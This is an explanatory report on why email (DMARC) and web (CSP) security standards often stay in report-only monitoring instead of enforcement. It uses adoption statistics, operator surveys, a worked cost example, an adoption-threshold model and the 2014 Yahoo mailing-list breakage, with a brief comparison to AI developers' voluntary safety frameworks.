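# Why safety standards stall in monitor-only mode and what pushes them to enforcement

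## How monitor-only mode works

Monitor-only mode is a setting in which a security standard's checks run and report violations but block nothing. Several email and web security standards have one. DMARC, an email standard, lets a domain's owner tell other people's mail servers what to do with messages forged in its name. Under the mildest policy, p=none, the owner requests no action against those messages. Content Security Policy (CSP), which lets a website limit the scripts that run on its pages, has a report-only version. The designers of both standards meant the mode as a step toward enforcement, in which the mail server refuses the forged message or the browser blocks the script. Many operators turn on monitoring but don't move on to enforcement. Developers of artificial intelligence may also stall at monitoring, since they test their models for dangerous abilities under voluntary policies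 and pledge stronger action for later.

Monitor-only mode exists because operators do not know what their own rules would break. An organisation of any size sends mail from more places than its IT department has on file. For example, marketing may have hired a newsletter company, and an old machine in a branch office may still email delivery notes. A rule against mail from unlisted sources would block this legitimate mail along with forgeries. Testing in advance is of limited help because the tests also miss the sources that nobody remembered. So the operator runs the rule on real traffic without blocking anything and looks at what it would have caught.

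### The checks behind DMARC

Anyone can type any address into the From line of an email. Two older standards, SPF and DKIM, address part of this problem. *Sender Policy Framework (SPF)* (Kitterman, 2014) specifies how a domain's owner can list the machines that may send its mail. The owner publishes the list in the DNS, the internet's public directory of domain names, and the receiving server checks whether the connecting machine is on it. With DKIM, the sending server signs the message with a private key and names a domain in the signature. The receiving server then verifies the signature with the public key that the named domain has published in the DNS.

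Neither SPF nor DKIM verifies the address in the From line. SPF checks the envelope sender, an address that mail servers exchange and readers rarely see, and a DKIM signature can name any domain. A scammer can therefore register a domain, publish a valid SPF record for it, and pass SPF while sending mail with a bank's address in the From line.

DMARC closes this gap by requiring alignment. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the current text of the standard (RFC 9989), requires the domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the domain in the From line. Under strict alignment, the two must be identical. Under relaxed alignment, which suits nearly all owners, they need only belong to the same organisation's domain, so news.example.com aligns with mail.example.com but not with mail.example.net.

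An owner joins DMARC by publishing one line of text in the DNS, under the name _dmarc.example.com:

`v=DMARC1; p=none; rua=mailto:dmarc-reports@example.com`

The first item gives the version. The second is the policy, and the third is the address to which the owner wants reports sent.

When a message arrives, the receiving server looks for a DMARC record at the domain in the From line, then at a parent domain if it finds none there. If neither has a record, DMARC does not apply. Otherwise, the server runs SPF and DKIM and compares each domain that passed with the From domain. The message passes DMARC if at least one of them aligns. The domain owner's policy applies only to messages that fail.

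With p=none, the domain owner expresses no preference about failing mail, and receivers must keep handling it as before. With p=quarantine, the owner declares such mail suspicious, though possibly genuine, and a typical receiver puts it in the spam folder. With p=reject, the owner declares that a failure clearly shows invalid use of the domain, and the receiving server can refuse the message while the sending server is still connected.

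### One invoice, one newsletter, one forgery

Suppose a furniture maker owns example.com, and its own server sends a customer an invoice. The same week, a supplier that the marketing department hired without telling IT sends out a newsletter with news@example.com in the From line. A fraudster also sends the customer a false invoice from accounts@example.com, with new bank details.

The real invoice comes from a listed machine and carries the company's signature, so it passes. The newsletter also passes SPF and DKIM, but for the supplier's domain, which does not align with example.com. The forgery passes SPF for a domain the fraudster owns, which does not align either.

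| Message | DMARC result | Under p=none | Under p=quarantine | Under p=reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine invoice | Pass | Normal handling | Normal handling | Normal handling |
| Newsletter from the unregistered supplier | Fail | Normal handling, appears in reports | Spam folder | Refused |
| Forged invoice | Fail | Normal handling, appears in reports | Spam folder | Refused |

(The last two columns assume a receiver that follows the owner's policy, and normal handling includes the receiver's ordinary spam filter, which may catch the forgery on other grounds.)

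DMARC treats the second and third rows the same way. The newsletter the company paid for and the attempt to rob its customers both come from a sender without authority to use the name, so no policy will let one through and stop the other. To separate them, the furniture maker has to have the supplier either sign the newsletter with a key published under example.com, or use an envelope sender within example.com, with the supplier's machines added to the matching SPF list. Either change gives the newsletter an aligned pass, so it is handled like the invoice in the first row and p=reject applies only to the forgery.

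Until the company makes the repair, p=none lets the newsletter through, but the false invoice also reaches customers whenever their spam filters miss it.

### Reports, and the path they are for

The furniture maker learns about the newsletter from its reports. Before DMARC, a sender had almost no way to count the genuine messages that failed authentication, except by waiting for some to bounce. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) Aggregate Reporting* (Brotman, 2026) specifies what receivers send back. A report normally covers one day of mail at one receiver. For each machine that sent mail under the domain, it gives the number of messages, the SPF and DKIM results with the domains they belong to, and what the receiver did with the messages. In Brotman's sample report, one machine sent 123 messages for example.com that failed SPF but passed DMARC on their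 DKIM signatures. A domain owner who saw this would check whether its SPF list omits that machine, or whether a forwarding service relays its mail.

In the furniture maker's case, a row with a few thousand messages and the supplier's domain in the DKIM column would probably lead to a phone call to marketing. The forgeries would show up as rows from unfamiliar machines. A person has to tell the two apart, which is hard to do from the raw files because they are in XML, a format meant for software. Many owners pay an outside service to interpret them.

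DMARC reports are incomplete. Receivers have no duty to send them, and some decline because of cost or privacy concerns. Some servers also refuse mail at the SPF stage, before they have seen the From line, so those messages never appear in a DMARC report. A count of failures also doesn't show exactly what enforcement would do, because a receiver can make exceptions. Brotman provides codes for the reasons, such as the message having come through a mailing list or a trusted forwarder. Still, an owner that reads a few months of reports learns far more about its own mail, and Brotman holds that owners who can see the effects of their policies become more willing to use strict ones.

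In Herr and Levine's account, the owner sets up SPF and DKIM, then creates a mailbox for reports and publishes a record with p=none. It uses the reports to audit its own sending, and it must repair every legitimate stream that fails before it attempts enforcement. Then it decides whether to enforce. Herr and Levine warn that an owner may need many months of reports before it can be sure, depending on how often it sends. For example, a company that mails tax statements only in January can't learn from June's reports whether they fail.

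Their definitions of the two states are stricter than everyday usage. A domain is in "Monitoring Mode" when the policy for it and all its subdomains is p=none, and the owner receives the reports and uses them to correct its authentication. A domain with p=none but no reporting address does not qualify, and receivers may not generate aggregate reports for it. "Enforcement" means that neither the domain nor any subdomain has a policy of p=none. The domain in Brotman's sample report is in neither state, because it has p=quarantine for itself and none for its subdomains.

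Anybody can look up a record and see its policy and whether it contains a reporting address, but nobody outside the organisation can see whether a person opens the reports.

An earlier version of DMARC let a domain owner move from monitoring to enforcement gradually, by requesting stricter treatment for a chosen percentage of failing messages. An owner could start at 5 per cent and work up. Receivers applied the setting reliably only at 0 and 100 per cent, and the 2026 text replaces it with a test flag that lowers the policy by one level. An owner that publishes p=reject with the flag on is asking receivers to treat failing messages as if the policy were p=quarantine.

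A DMARC record has no field for an expiry date or for a date when p=none should change to another policy. The domain owner has to decide to make the change, and may have good reason not to, since Herr and Levine advise some kinds of domain not to use p=reject. The record looks the same whether the owner chose to stay at p=none or forgot about it.

### The report-only header on the web

CSP guards against a different attack, cross-site scripting, in which an attacker inserts a script into someone else's web page, for instance through a comment field, and the visitor's browser runs it as if it belonged there. Researchers proposed CSP in 2010 to limit the damage, according to *Complex Security Policy?* by Roth, Barron and colleagues. With each page, the site sends a header, a line of instructions hidden from the visitor, that lists the sources from which the page may load scripts, images and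 other content, and the browser blocks content from any other source.

A site that wants to watch first sends the same list under another name:

`Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only: script-src 'self'; report-to csp-reports`

A content security policy can, for example, allow scripts only from the site itself. *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), a working draft from W3C, the web's main standards body, labels every policy either "enforce" or "report". The browser checks the page's content against the policy and reports violations in both cases, but blocks them only under "enforce". The header that sets a report-only policy must specify where to send the reports. MDN's *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only header*, a reference page for web developers, warns that the header does nothing without a destination.

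If the furniture maker's web shop loads a payment form from another company's server, and an attacker has slipped in a script from a third server, report-only mode lets both load and reports both. If the shop enforces the policy without changing it, the browser blocks both and customers cannot pay. The shop again needs to read the reports and add the payment company to the list before enforcing the policy. W3C describes developers using the header in this way. They start from their best estimate of how the site behaves, watch for violations, and enforce the policy once they are confident.

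A site can send both CSP headers at once, enforcing a loose policy while it tests a tighter one. Roth and colleagues regard this as the preferred way to roll out restrictions. DMARC lacks this option because a domain owner can have only one policy in force for any given address. If the owner publishes a second record at the same name, receivers discard both.

### Who declares and who enforces

In both standards, one party declares the policy and another, the enforcing party, carries it out. The domain owner publishes p=reject, but a mail server belonging to Google or the customer's employer refuses the message. The website's owner lists the permitted scripts, and the visitor's browser blocks any others.

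The declaration binds some enforcing parties more tightly than others. W3C requires a browser to enforce each policy that arrives in the ordinary CSP header. Mail receivers have much more freedom, because Herr and Levine let them make the final decision on every message. A receiver may accept mail that fails under p=reject and may reject mail that passes, but it must not reject a message solely because of the published policy. Publishing p=reject is therefore a request, and how much protection the domain owner gets depends on servers it does not run.

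Because receivers may judge mail by their own rules, they can also set conditions that no domain owner asked for. For example, a receiver could refuse mail from domains that have not set up authentication at all. Receivers can therefore put pressure on domain owners to leave monitor-only mode before the owners feel ready.

The terms carry over to artificial intelligence with some adjustment. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its AI safety framework is its published policy for testing those models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards they need. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon, at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. An if-then commitment is the developer's pledge to take a stated action, such as delaying a model's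 release, if the model crosses the threshold. Under a purely voluntary framework, the developer has to enforce its own policy.

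## How many deployments stop at monitoring, and why

In 2026, about half of the popular domains with a DMARC record were not enforcing it. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* found 458,467 domains with a record among the million most popular on the web, and 46.9 per cent of those asked receivers to quarantine or reject all failing mail. A month later, Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* put the enforcing share at 64.0 per cent. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report*, which covers 1.8 million domains, put it at 43.9 per cent, and Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* implies 48.6 per cent.

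| Count | Domains examined | With a DMARC record | Enforcing, share of records | Enforcing, share of all domains examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyDMARC, early 2026 | 1.8 million | 937,931 | 43.9% | 22.9% |
| Report URI, 13 June | 819,002 | 398,597 | 48.6% | 23.7% |
| Berezin, 18 July | about 1 million | 458,467 | 46.9% | about 21.5% |
| Chenard, 14 August | 99,300 | about 57,700 | 64.0% | 37.2% |

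The last two columns are easy to confuse. The same data can produce a headline that a quarter of domains enforce DMARC or one that half do, because the first counts domains with no DMARC record and the second leaves them out. The share of records is the better figure for judging how many deployments get stuck at monitoring.

Chenard's result is higher mainly because he covered only the 100,000 most popular domains, whose owners tend to have more staff and more to lose. A rough check supports this, though the two lists and dates don't match exactly. If his domains were the top tenth of Berezin's list, about 44 per cent of the other 400,000 or so domains with records would be enforcing, which is close to EasyDMARC's figure for its much longer list. Definitions of enforcement also differ, since Berezin leaves out any domain that requests strict treatment for only a percentage of its failing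 mail, whereas EasyDMARC goes by the policy alone.

Three of the four counts come from vendors, which gain when readers see p=none as a problem to fix. EasyDMARC sells DMARC monitoring and management, Chenard is chief executive of the email authentication firm Palisade, and Report URI sells a service that collects violation reports. The fourth comes from Berezin, who runs a measurement project at a company called Live Direct Marketing, with data from OpenINTEL, a project of the University of Twente and two partners. Anyone can repeat the counts because DNS records are public, and the four agree fairly well after allowing for domain popularity. The vendors' explanations of why domains stay at p=none deserve more caution than their totals.

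### More enforcement, same share

EasyDMARC counted 233,249 enforcing domains in 2023 and 411,935 in 2026, a rise of 77 per cent. Valid DMARC records grew slightly faster over the same period, by 79 per cent, from 523,921 to 937,931, so the enforcing share slipped from 44.5 to 43.9 per cent. The number of domains at p=none grew from about 291,000 to 526,000.

The stall is therefore in the share, and these totals don't show what individual domains did. If all 414,010 additional records started at p=none, then about 61 per cent of the domains that were monitoring in 2023 must have moved to enforcement within three years, and monitor-only mode is working much as its designers intended. But the totals for both years would be the same if none of the monitoring domains had moved and 43 per cent of the newcomers had enforced from their first day. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, and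 the list of top domains will also have changed.

The share of enforcing domains did rise over a longer period. In *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks*, Hu and Wang (2018) scanned a million popular domains in October 2017 and found 45,580 valid DMARC records, of which 35,363 were p=none. About 22 per cent of the domains with records were enforcing, less than half the share in Berezin's similar-sized list nine years later. Most of that gain must have come before EasyDMARC's first snapshot in 2023.

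Berezin also reports that the enforcing share fell by 0.44 percentage points in the 30 days before his snapshot. A month is a short time, and a batch of new p=none records would lower the share even if no domain abandoned enforcement.

### Websites followed for seven years

Finding out whether operators move beyond monitoring requires following the same operators over time. Roth and colleagues tracked the use of CSP on 10,000 websites that had stayed popular from 2012 to 2018. They used the headers that the Internet Archive had saved with its copies of each site's pages, taking at most one copy a day.

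In that period, 449 of the sites tested a content-restricting policy in report-only mode, and more than half of them never enforced any policy. Roth and colleagues put the number at 251 (56 per cent), but their detailed breakdown gives 233 (52 per cent).

Of the 216 sites that went on to enforce any policy, only 130 restricted content. The other 86 used CSP for easier jobs, such as telling the browser to load everything over encrypted connections (HTTPS). So just 29 per cent of the sites that tested a content policy ended up enforcing one.

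Researchers still rely on these old data. *Fetch Me If You Can* (2026), a study of a different browser defence, repeats the 56 per cent figure. That figure probably overstates the share of sites that would never enforce, because a site that began testing in late 2018 had only weeks to start enforcing before the data ended.

Some sites also had a good reason to stop. The online marketplace AliExpress began testing in September 2015 with a list that grew to 35 permitted sources. By June 2016 its test policy allowed content from anywhere, and the only policy it later enforced was an instruction to use HTTPS. The test had presumably shown that a real restriction would break the site, and monitor-only mode let AliExpress learn this without turning away any customers. Roth and colleagues call this "failing gracefully", though it left the site without the protection a restriction would have given.

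Airbnb did reach enforcement, but it took more than three years to keep a restrictive policy in place. The company started in report-only mode in November 2014 with 17 permitted script sources. It first enforced a policy in May 2015, switched it off eight days later, and restored it after another two weeks. For the next two and a half years it enforced a policy that let any HTTPS site supply scripts, and changed that policy 222 times. In January 2018 Airbnb enforced a policy that allowed scripts only from listed sources, but withdrew it within three days. A policy of this kind finally stayed in place from March 2018.

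Other sites moved from enforcement back to monitoring. ResearchGate, a network for scientists, tried 29 times to enforce a policy, returned to report-only mode in September 2018, and dropped CSP altogether that November.

Some sites are in report-only mode because their software came that way, not because somebody decided to test a policy. In March 2016, Calzavara, Rabitti and Bugliesi, in *Content Security Problems?*, found CSP on 8,133 of the million most popular sites, 5,016 of them in report-only mode. But 3,432 had the same policy, a default in the shop software Shopify. Many of those shopkeepers had probably never heard of CSP, so counting them would greatly overstate how many operators tested a policy and were then afraid to enforce it.

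### Enforced policies that block very little

An operator can also leave monitor-only mode by enforcing a policy so loose that nothing breaks. In Report URI's crawl of June 2026, 170,057 of the 819,002 sites that responded had a CSP, up from roughly 1,400 ten years earlier. Of the 2026 policies, 46.8 per cent contained the setting `unsafe-inline`. When applied to scripts, this setting allows the browser to run code written directly into the page. Attackers usually inject that kind of code, so the policy then gives little protection against cross-site scripting.

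The true share of useless policies is probably lower than 46.8 per cent. About a quarter of the policies contain a nonce, a random value that the server attaches to each genuine script so that the browser can recognise it. Modern browsers ignore `unsafe-inline` when a nonce is present, and some sites keep both so that old browsers still work. If every policy with a nonce also contained `unsafe-inline`, the share of policies that the setting leaves open would drop to about 22 per cent.

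At the end of 2018, Roth and colleagues found the setting in almost 90 per cent of the policies meant to restrict scripts. Report URI's much lower recent figure is not directly comparable, because it is a share of all sites with a CSP, including those that use it only for other purposes.

Sites keep `unsafe-inline` because their own pages need it. Web developers often attach scripts directly to buttons and links, and a nonce cannot approve these. Of the 467 sites Roth and colleagues studied that never removed their insecure settings, 68 per cent had such scripts on the front page alone. Suppliers' scripts insert more while the page is running. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) reports an earlier study by Steffens and colleagues, which found that 86 per cent of sites could not do without `unsafe-inline` because of scripts inserted this way.

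Only 40 of the 10,000 sites that Roth and colleagues followed had a meaningfully strict policy in force at the end of 2018. Sixteen were pornography sites with identical lists of permitted sources. Their operators first rewrote the offending scripts on one site, saw that the change worked, and then repeated it on the others every week or two.

### Fear of blocking one's own mail

When operators are asked why they hold back, they first mention the risk of breaking something. For *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017), Hu, Peng and Wang asked the email administrators of 4,000 popular domains why so few used SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and why those who did chose lenient policies. Nine agreed to answer, two in interviews and seven in writing, which the authors acknowledge is far too few for statistics. Only three of the nine services had published both an SPF and a DMARC record, so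 much of what the administrators said concerns hesitation about starting at all. Still, administrators rarely discuss their defences with outsiders, and these nine gave specific reasons.

One wrote that domain owners "may fear that they've forgotten something" and that receivers will then reject their mail. A university administrator explained that departments buy email marketing tools without telling the central IT office. Strict enforcement requires somebody to find all of these tools and prevent new ones from appearing, and many administrators don't have time for that.

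Website operators gave Roth and colleagues similar answers. In 2019 the researchers wrote to 2,699 sites about a related security setting, and 117 replied. Of these, 24 volunteered that they had tried to restrict content with CSP but had postponed it or given up. In a follow-up survey, 29 of the 31 operators who already knew about CSP thought it could help protect their site against injected scripts. But 23 of the 31 said their site would not work if they switched on a reasonably secure policy straight away, and only two said it would.

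The sample was small and self-selected, so Roth and colleagues repeated the survey after a talk at a security conference. The security professionals there were more optimistic than the first group, but only half of the 18 who considered CSP viable thought their own site could run a secure policy.

Large companies fear for forgotten senders, but small operators may distrust the receivers. Sean Kamath, who runs two mail servers for his family, commented under Berezin's article that Google already marked much of his mail as spam. He had considered p=quarantine but feared it would make matters worse, though he admitted it might help.

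### Harm that falls on somebody else

When a fraudster forges a company's email address, the person who pays the false invoice is usually a customer or supplier, and the company may never hear of it. But the company finds out quickly if enforcing DMARC stops one of its genuine invoices from arriving.

When Hu and colleagues studied email administrators in 2017, one at an email provider said, "I am not motivated to set up SPF". The administrator wanted other domains to set it up, since their records would protect the provider's own users. The reward for publishing one's own records is a better reputation, which Hu and colleagues call relatively vague. Two of the administrators added that a domain suffered no penalty for publishing nothing. Since 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to publish a DMARC record, but they accept p=none.

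Participants did expect banks and popular online services to care, since forgeries directly damage their reputations. Enforcement among American companies fits this expectation. In EasyDMARC's report, more than 80 per cent of the Fortune 500, the country's largest companies by revenue, enforce DMARC. Among the Inc. 5000, a list of fast-growing private companies, more than half of those with valid records are at p=none. But Fortune 500 companies also have bigger security departments, so their higher rate of enforcement could reflect greater motivation, greater resources or both.

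### Reports that nobody reads

Operators who are afraid of blocking genuine mail could reduce the risk by reading DMARC reports, but many cannot receive them because their DMARC record gives no address for the reports. The share without an address is 20.7 per cent in Chenard's sample of popular domains and about 41 per cent in EasyDMARC's larger sample. In EasyDMARC's data, the share was about a third of valid records in 2023, and the number of such domains has since more than doubled, from about 176,000 to 384,000.

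Some DMARC records list a reporting address that cannot receive mail. Hureau, Bayer and colleagues (2024), in *Spoofed Emails*, found records with addresses at 9,121 unregistered domain names. The organisation cannot receive reports sent to such an address, but a stranger who registered the domain could. These mistakes are rare, but each suggests that nobody noticed when the reports failed to arrive.

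Reading the reports also costs money. *The Coverage Gap* (2026), which compares Chile's cybersecurity disclosure rules with those of other countries, calls collecting and interpreting the reports the most expensive step in running DMARC, a step the British government has taken over for its own public bodies. Kamath had not set up any processing for his reports and wrote that he had no time for it. Berezin replied that a free program turns the files into a usable format after one evening's work. Both may well be right, because converting the files is easy, but someone still has to ask the marketing department who hired the newsletter company.

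### A bare record satisfies the checklist

The most common DMARC record in Berezin's data is `v=DMARC1; p=none;`, with nothing after it. He found it at 58,064 domains, and at another 32,682 without the last semicolon. Together, these domains make up a fifth of all domains with records and more than a third of those not fully enforcing.

These records request no action and no reports, so they don't meet even Herr and Levine's definition of monitoring mode. Berezin thinks their owners copied a starter record to meet a requirement and never looked at it again. He links this to the 2024 sender rules, which required a record. EasyDMARC gives the same explanation for the rise in its count of valid records from 523,921 in 2023 to 858,782 in 2025.

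The timing fits, and it's hard to think of another use for a record like this. Still, we can't tell from the text of a record who put it there. A hosting company could have added the same line for thousands of customers, much as Shopify did with CSP. In that case the owners never began a rollout.

A rule that measures progress by whether a record exists will count these 90,746 domains as successes. Their owners have no further reason to act, and they receive no reports that might give them one.

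### Nobody's job, and no date

Moving to enforcement takes several people: one to edit the DNS, one who knows which suppliers send mail, and one with the authority to make marketing change its newsletter service. Hu and colleagues quote a university administrator who said their team had "very limited control" over its own DNS. If no manager is responsible for the whole job, each person can reasonably leave it to another.

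Report URI's ten years of crawls offer indirect evidence that ownership matters. Settings that a hosting or network company can switch on for its customers spread quickly, but settings that each site's owner had to come back and finish configuring did not. Report URI lists DMARC enforcement among the settings that "stalled without active ownership". The company sells a service to these site owners, but the contrast appears in several unrelated settings.

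Chenard found that 76.0 per cent of domains with a DMARC record enforce it if their mail goes through a recognised security gateway, a filtering service placed in front of the mailboxes. For domains using Google Workspace, the figure is 62.1 per cent, after he adjusted for popularity. The difference may arise because an organisation with a separate gateway has probably put somebody in charge of email security. Chenard rightly warns that it doesn't prove that the choice of provider affects enforcement.

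Someone has to stay responsible for a site's CSP after enforcement begins. At the end of 2018, about a tenth of the sites using CSP were still changing their policy at least once a month because their pages and suppliers kept changing.

A deadline would give these people a reason to meet, but neither standard sets one, so an administrator can keep postponing enforcement without ever being late. Gerasim Hovhannisyan, chief executive of EasyDMARC, predicted in March 2026 that many organisations would stay in monitoring mode unless mailbox providers and regulators kept up the pressure. He has a commercial interest in that pressure, but a simple calculation shows why he may be right.

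### What enforcement costs the operator

Suppose the furniture maker has grown, and several departments now use outside companies to send its mail. If it published p=reject tomorrow, receivers would refuse 2,000 genuine messages a month. Each lost message costs the company $5 on average in missed orders and staff time, or $10,000 a month in all. Enforcement would also prevent $20,000 of fraud a month. The company itself bears only $5,000 of that, in refunds and complaints, and its customers and their banks bear the other $15,000. (All of these figures are invented.)

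| Monthly effect of enforcing | Furniture maker | Customers and banks | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud prevented | +$5,000 | +$15,000 | +$20,000 |
| Genuine mail lost, before repairs | −$10,000 | $0 | −$10,000 |
| **Net, before repairs** | **−$5,000** | **+$15,000** | **+$10,000** |
| Genuine mail lost, after repairs | −$500 | $0 | −$500 |
| **Net, after repairs** | **+$4,500** | **+$15,000** | **+$19,500** |

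Before any repairs, enforcement would make society $10,000 a month better off and the furniture maker $5,000 a month worse off. A manager who looks only at the company's accounts will stay at p=none, which is the right financial decision for the company.

If the company spent $30,000 on finding its senders and fixing their authentication, it would cut the cost of lost mail to $500 a month. Enforcement would then earn the company $4,500 a month, and the repair would pay for itself in just under seven months, a return most businesses would be happy with.

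But the manager has to know these numbers. The 2,000 messages appear only in the DMARC reports, and a company that doesn't read them can't estimate what a repair would achieve. The fraud is even harder to see, because many victims never tell the company whose name the fraudster used. If the manager thinks fraud costs the company $1,000 a month instead of $5,000, the expected gain after repairs falls to $500 a month, and the same $30,000 takes five years to recover. The $30,000 would also come out of the IT budget, while much of the saving would go to sales and customer service.

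The share of the fraud the company bears matters just as much. Without repairs, the company gains from enforcing only if it bears more than half of the $20,000 monthly fraud. With repairs, the number of months it takes to recover the cost is $30,000 divided by (the company's monthly share of the fraud minus $500). If the company bore all $20,000, it would recover the money in just under seven weeks.

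### The adoption threshold

The furniture maker's calculation treats every other organisation's behaviour as fixed. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) models the adoption of security technologies whose benefit depends on how many others use them.

In Ozment and Schechter's model, each user *i* has a cost *c* of adopting the technology and gets a benefit *b(A)* that depends on the set *A* of users who have already adopted. The benefit never shrinks as the set grows. A user adopts once *b(A)* exceeds *c*, and until then can wait without penalty. If the benefit to the first few users is below their cost, nobody starts, even though many would gain if all of them adopted together. They call this the bootstrapping problem.

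To draw the curve, they assume that every user gets the same benefit and that each new adopter adds less than the one before. If *x* is the fraction of users who have adopted and *M* is the benefit when everyone has, the benefit to each is

*B(x)* = ln(1 + *Qx*), where *Q* = e^*M* − 1.

Adoption spreads by itself once *B(x)* exceeds *c*, which happens when *x* is greater than (e^*c* − 1)/(e^*M* − 1). With a full benefit of 4 units, the threshold is about 12 per cent of users at a cost of 2 and about 36 per cent at a cost of 3. The full benefit exceeds the cost in both cases, but at the higher cost three times as many users have to adopt before the next one has a reason to.

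Ozment and Schechter use email to illustrate a further difficulty with authentication. Bob receives an unsigned message that claims to be from Alice. The message is a forgery if Alice signs all her mail, but it may be genuine if she hasn't adopted signing, and Bob can't tell which is the case. He can accept all unsigned mail and lose the benefit of checking signatures, or reject it all and lose mail from everyone who hasn't adopted signing. He will start rejecting unsigned mail only when few enough people have yet to adopt signing.

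DMARC, which came later, partly solves Bob's problem by letting him look up Alice's policy. A policy of p=reject means she expects her genuine mail to pass. But if her policy is p=none, he still can't tell whether the failing message is a forgery or a newsletter she forgot about. Receivers face this uncertainty with every domain that stays at p=none.

Hu and colleagues adapted the model to SPF, DKIM and DMARC. For a domain that handles email, they expect the benefit to rise as others adopt, because the domain can verify more of its incoming mail. The cost falls at the same time, but never to zero, because forwarding and mailing lists still cause failures. For a domain that handles no email but that a fraudster could still imitate, they treat both benefit and cost as constant. If the cost of such a domain's record exceeds the benefit today, it will still exceed it when everyone else has adopted.

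The furniture maker does handle email, but its decision to enforce looks more like the flat case. Publishing p=reject doesn't help it check incoming mail, and it loses the same $10,000 of messages however many other companies enforce. The benefit depends on receivers honouring its policy, which the largest can already do. If most operators are in this position, growth in DMARC records won't create a tipping point in enforcement. That would fit EasyDMARC's figures, which show the number of records nearly doubling while the enforcing share stayed at about 44 per cent, although a steady inflow of beginners would produce the same pattern.

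When waiting for others doesn't help, the operator's own incentives have to change. Ozment and Schechter discuss fines for not adopting, subsidies, and bundling the technology with something users already want. They also describe technologies that are useful within a single organisation. SSH, a secure way to log in to a distant computer, spread easily because a company that switched its own staff and servers got nearly the full benefit at once.

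Requirements that cover only part of the network may not be enough to make a standard widespread. Visa and Mastercard made online merchants adopt HTTPS, and the merchants complied. But in 2006 the whole internet had fewer than 300,000 of the certificates HTTPS needs, while .com alone had 40 million registered names.

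## When enforcement blocks legitimate use

The furniture maker could fix its newsletter because it had hired the supplier and could tell it what to change. It has no such influence over the many other systems that relay its employees' mail. Some of these routinely break authentication. Mailing lists, which forward each member's message to the others, cause the most trouble.

Suppose the furniture maker has published p=reject. Anna, who works there, writes from anna@example.com to a woodworkers' list at example.org. Ben subscribes to the list with an account at a large mail provider.

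1. Anna's message reaches the list with a valid DKIM signature from example.com, so it passes DMARC.
2. The list software adds "[woodwork]" to the subject line and a footer explaining how to unsubscribe. The signature covered the original text, so it no longer verifies.
3. The list sends out the copies with its own address as the envelope sender, so that error messages come back to it. SPF passes, but for example.org, which does not align with Anna's domain.
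4. Ben's provider finds no aligned pass, looks up the policy for example.com, and refuses the message.
5. The list software reads the refusal as a sign that Ben's mailbox no longer works. After enough refusals it suspends or removes him.

Ben loses his subscription because of a policy that Anna's employer published, and he and Anna may never learn why. Problems like this arise only when a domain's policy is stricter than p=none. *Interoperability Issues between Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Martin, Lear and colleagues, 2016) lists many other services that have them, including office scanners that send mail in their owner's name and calendar software that reissues somebody else's invitation.

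Simple forwarding does less damage. Herr and Levine give the example of a bank that writes to a customer's alumni address, which the university forwards to another mailbox. SPF fails because the university's server is not on the bank's list, but the DKIM signature usually survives because forwarding does not change the message. They therefore forbid domains with p=reject from relying on SPF alone.

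### Yahoo and AOL in 2014

On Friday 4 April 2014, Yahoo switched yahoo.com, the domain its customers use for personal mail, to p=reject without advance notice. According to *Yahoo to expand use of strict DMARC policy* (2015), an account by the group that promotes DMARC, attackers had secretly collected data on who knew whom and were sending millions of people phishing messages that appeared to come from acquaintances with Yahoo accounts.

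Word to the Wise's *Yahoo Statement on DMARC policy* (2014) reproduces Yahoo's explanation, which reported that the forgers "were nearly stopped in their tracks" overnight and apologised because receivers were rejecting many legitimate messages that third parties sent for its customers. Yahoo gave no figures for either effect, but AOL evidently found the result convincing, since it adopted the same policy on 22 April when it faced a similar attack.

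John Levine, who now co-edits the DMARC standard, noticed the change when a member of his church's mailing list posted from a Yahoo address. Gmail, Hotmail, Comcast and Yahoo itself all rejected the message, he wrote in *Yahoo addresses a security problem by breaking every mailing list* (2014). They rejected mail from Levine's lists even though the lists served groups such as folk dancers, sent no spam and had SPF and DKIM in order. Some engineers had argued that large receivers knew which servers ran mailing lists and would exempt them. Other list managers told Levine that their mail was being rejected too. Simes (2014), in *Yahoo DMARC breakage*, confirmed the problem on several lists and put every Yahoo subscriber under moderation.

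Levine thought Yahoo should have blocked the forgeries at its own servers. As he understood it, the criminals were posing as Yahoo in mail to Yahoo's users, in which case a private filter might have been enough. But if they were also writing to people with accounts elsewhere, as the promoters say, Yahoo needed other companies to reject the forgeries too, and publishing a policy was the obvious way to ask them.

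AOL told affected senders that "we sincerely regret the inconvenience to you." Mike Hale (2014) replied, "No they don't," in *Re: AOL Mail updates DMARC policy to 'reject'*, a message to a list for network operators. Grooten (2014), in *Yahoo's DMARC policy wreaks havoc among mailing lists*, similarly thought that too few people used mailing lists for Yahoo to care about them when its domain was being abused so heavily.

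If he was right, Yahoo was in the opposite position to the furniture maker, which would have paid for a benefit that went mostly to others. Enforcement benefited Yahoo's own customers, while much of the burden fell on volunteers who ran lists for churches and dance groups. An owner that ignores the effects on others can enforce too early as well as too late.

Yahoo handled its next step better. In October 2015 it gave four weeks' notice before extending the policy to ymail.com and rocketmail.com.

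### How the lists adapted

List managers could not change Yahoo's policy, so they modified their software to work around it. Levine made his replace Yahoo addresses in the From line with "Address redacted". The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, wrote a filter that added the suffix .INVALID to such addresses, as its *DMARC filtering on lists that munge messages* explains. The 30-line filter looked up each sender's policy, so it would also catch any domain that published p=reject later.

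Most lists now put their own address in the From line and sign the message, so that it passes DMARC for the list's domain. Some use one address for everybody, while others give each author a separate address that forwards replies. Either way, members no longer see the author's real address and may find it harder to reply privately. Martin and colleagues concede that rewriting the From line may partly defeat the purpose of DMARC, since the line no longer identifies the author's domain. A list could avoid these problems by leaving messages unmodified, but its members would lose the subject tags and footers they are used to.

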